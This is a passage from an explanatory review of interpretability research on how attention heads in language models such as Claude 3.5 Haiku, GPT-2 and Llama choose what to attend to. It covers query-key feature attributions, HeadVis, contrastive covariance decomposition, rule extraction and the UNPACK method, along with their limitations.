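The score is 5.7, and most of it comes from one pair. If the exponentials of the other positions' scores add up to 30, the attention weight on "Sally" is e^5.7 / (e^5.7 + 30), or 0.91. Without the feature for aunts and uncles, the score falls to 0.9 and the weight to 0.08. Researchers can test predictions like this in the real model.

### Testing the reasons in Claude 3.5 Haiku

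For the real prompt, Kamath and colleagues first calculated how much each head contributed to the link between "Sally" and the prediction. In the heads that contributed most, one kind of match raised the score for any name, and another raised it for names of aunts and uncles. They then removed the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally" from the keys of about 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. They left the value vectors unchanged, so "Sally" could still pass on its content. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead. This is much stronger evidence than the attention map, because changing the proposed reason for the attention also changed the prediction.

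The step that carries "Aunt" to the first "Sally" was also more specific than in the small models. The attention scores came mainly from a match between features for first names and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". But Kamath and colleagues left out the role of position, so their account does not explain how the model would choose between two people with the same title.

In the multiple-choice prompt, the heads that produced the answer attended to a feature for "correct answer" at the tokens of option B. They tended to do this in any text, but more strongly when the prompt called for a choice between options. When Kamath and colleagues weakened this feature in the keys at option B and added it at A or C, the model's answer changed accordingly. This explains how Haiku gets from a marked option to a letter, but only partly how it recognises 1945 as correct, because the links between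 the question and the marked option ran through parts of the hidden states that the features did not capture.

In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues asked a model whether a banana is yellow and, in a second version, whether it is red. In some heads, the features for "yellow" and "banana" match and raise the attention between the two words, while "red" and "banana" lower it. In other heads, the effects are reversed. Heads of the first kind signal that the statement is plausible, and heads of the second kind signal that something is wrong with it. The researchers found no clear sign that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the colour in the question. Replacing one "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both groups of heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

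The method can also explain attention between words with opposite meanings. When Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", features for "opposite" in the queries help the heads attend to "petit" (small). The heads also turn "small" into "large". Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model repeat "petit" or predict synonyms of it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in a model trained for sparser attention, in which a few heads turn features for "large" into features for "small".

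### The same heads on general text

A head may do one thing in a carefully chosen prompt and something else in most other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing a head's attention over a large collection of texts, together with its query-key attributions, and uses it to examine several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers already knew one early-layer head from a study of how the model tracks the length of a line. On general text, it turned out to have three unrelated behaviours:

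- It attends from one line break to an earlier one, which helps to calculate the line's length.
- It connects the two tokens of a year, for example "776" with "1" in 1776.
- It connects the pieces of a long word, for example "ability" with "interpret" in "interpretability".

The queries, keys and outputs for these behaviours formed separate clusters, so the differences were not just in how people sorted the tokens. But such a description can still be incomplete. The feature pairs suggested that the head would connect the tokens of any year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the maps nor the feature pairs had shown.

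The head that selects multiple-choice answers gave the opposite result. None of the texts in which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question, yet its uses in those texts looked related. It attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it, for example when classifying sentiment or following a dialogue between two speakers. Different features were active in each case, but the head's key matrix mapped them to similar directions. Luger and colleagues think the head has one general function, although they are not fully convinced and cannot yet define it precisely enough to test.

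### A country and a foreign city

The last example from Luger and colleagues is a head that often attends between places, and tends to connect places that don't belong together. In a sentence that mentioned both Messi and Modrić, "Madrid" attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did. They then wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in a certain country, although one is not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

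The head's matrices explain this pattern. In the hidden states, countries and their own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head turns countries into queries and cities into keys, the average cosine is −0.47 for a country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. All three figures use vectors with the average over countries or cities subtracted. A country's own cities therefore get low scores, and more attention goes to the foreign city.

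The same head produced a link that looks like noise on an attention map. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. The pair of features that raised the attention score most was one for Ivory Coast and one for Zambia. The weight on "a" fell to 0.08 when Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 when they replaced it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital.

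An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written Zambian features into the hidden state at "a". The later head's keys then picked up those features. A reader who saw only the tokens could not have known that the position labelled "a" carried information about Zambia, or that this was why "Ivory" attended to it. They might well have dismissed the link, or removed it along with other attention to common words.

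This explanation is only partial. When Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with 51 other African countries in turn, the median weight on "a" was 0.27. This is well above the weight for Zambia, as the explanation predicts, but far below the original text's 0.87, so most of the attention there depended on something more specific than a mismatch between countries. Many of the head's other examples did not clearly fit the pattern either, and some did not involve places at all.

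### Low-rank components of the score

Query-key attributions require a trained dictionary of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid this by comparing queries and keys directly. They choose a property, such as being a fruit, and collect keys that match the query in this property (k₊) and keys that do not (k₋). They then calculate

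ΔC = average of q k₊ᵀ − average of q k₋ᵀ

Each product is a table containing every entry of the query multiplied by every entry of a key. For the query (1, 1), a matching key (2, 1) gives the rows (2, 1) and (2, 1), and a non-matching key (0, 1) gives (0, 1) and (0, 1). The difference between these tables, ΔC, has the rows (2, 0) and (2, 0). Only the first column is nonzero because the keys differ only in their first entry. In a real head, singular value decomposition splits ΔC into the directions in the queries and keys that carry the property.

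Lee and colleagues applied this to prompts that put objects in boxes and ask, for example, which box the jam is in. A head in Llama-3.1-8B could find the box through the word "jam", or through order, by matching the second object with the second box. Both affected the scores. Of the 128 dimensions in the queries and keys, order occupied two or three and the word usually nine or ten. Swapping both components between two boxes' keys moved most of the attention to the other box, while swapping random components of the same size hardly changed it.

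Because the attention score is linear in the query, researchers could also divide it into an order component, a word component and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the order component partly favoured a wrong box, which was hard to see in the final weights. The method therefore helps separate two reasons for the same attention. Its main limitation is that researchers must know which property to look for, and the model may not represent that property as one unit.

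### Rules for when a feature fires

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for general rules instead of explanations of single texts. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of heads in GPT-2 small and tried to predict each feature from pairs of input features. For example, one feature in the first layer is active mainly at "then" when "If" came earlier.

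Other rules depend on a word being absent. For example, one feature is active at "com" after "://", as in a web address. If "twitter" occurs in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature. People who describe a feature from the texts where it is most active would miss this rule, because those texts rarely contain the suppressing word. Friedman and colleagues added suppressing words to the start of texts and found that the more copies they added, the weaker the features became on average. They also found features that depend on how often a word occurs.

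About 100 "if … then" rules were enough to describe most features well, but the descriptions were worse in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the texts in which a feature was most active from randomly chosen texts in which it was inactive. It therefore does not show how well the rules work on borderline cases.

### Tracing queries, keys and values together

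*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduced UNPACK, a method that works backwards from the predicted word through the model's components. At each head, it divides the credit equally among three branches, one each for the earlier components that built the query, the key and the value. It needs one run of the model and no training, gradients or ablations.

One test of UNPACK used a known mechanism in GPT-2 small. After "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model predicts "Alice". Earlier ablation experiments had found that certain heads copy a name to the output, and that other heads, the suppressing heads, change the copying heads' queries so that the copying heads do not attend to the repeated name, "Bob". UNPACK recovered this mechanism. Among the components feeding the copying heads' queries, the suppressing heads had a median rank of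 1 and appeared in every test. Among those feeding the keys, they had a median rank of 10 and appeared in only 48 per cent of tests. An ordinary word score could not distinguish influence through the queries from influence through the keys.

Following the credit back to the input also gives each word a score. Chen and colleagues blanked words in order of score, starting either with the highest or with the lowest, and measured the gap between the resulting probabilities. A larger gap is better. The gap was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.066 for AttnLRP and −0.001 for a random order.

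However, credit does not always reflect causal effect. The first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, even when no name was repeated, whereas credit for the heads known to matter fell sharply without the repetition. This may be partly because UNPACK divides credit according to each component's share of the raw score. A component that raises the scores of all positions equally gets credit, although the softmax cancels its effect.

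### Competition, backups and missing features

Explaining a score does not fully explain the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. If "Sally" has a score of 4 and its only competitor has 2, the weight on "Sally" is 0.88. Raising the competitor's score to 6 lowers that weight to 0.12, even though the feature pairs between "Aunt" and "Sally" have not changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for all positions, but they still have to look for important competitors by hand. Luger and colleagues add that a head could attend to one kind of word if it is present and to another kind otherwise, and that studying one link at a time would miss this.

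Heads can also compensate for one another, as Maka and colleagues suspected in translation. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed to change fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of the rest, which suggests that later heads had been taking over the attention that the changed heads lost. Copy suppression causes another kind of compensation. When McDougall and colleagues removed three heads that copy names in GPT-2, the suppressing heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39 per cent of the recovery in later heads.

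The feature methods depend on the quality of their features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) points out that much of this research assumes heads attend to tokens because specific features are present. If a dictionary lacks an important feature, its effect ends up in the error terms, which have no interpretation. People also name the features by looking at examples, and a name may be broader or narrower than what the feature responds to.

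A single head may not be the right unit to explain. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a model to replace an attention layer, and each of the model's features could draw on several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement needed about two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They describe these results as preliminary. Luger and colleagues still know of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behaviour can be understood only by looking at several heads together.
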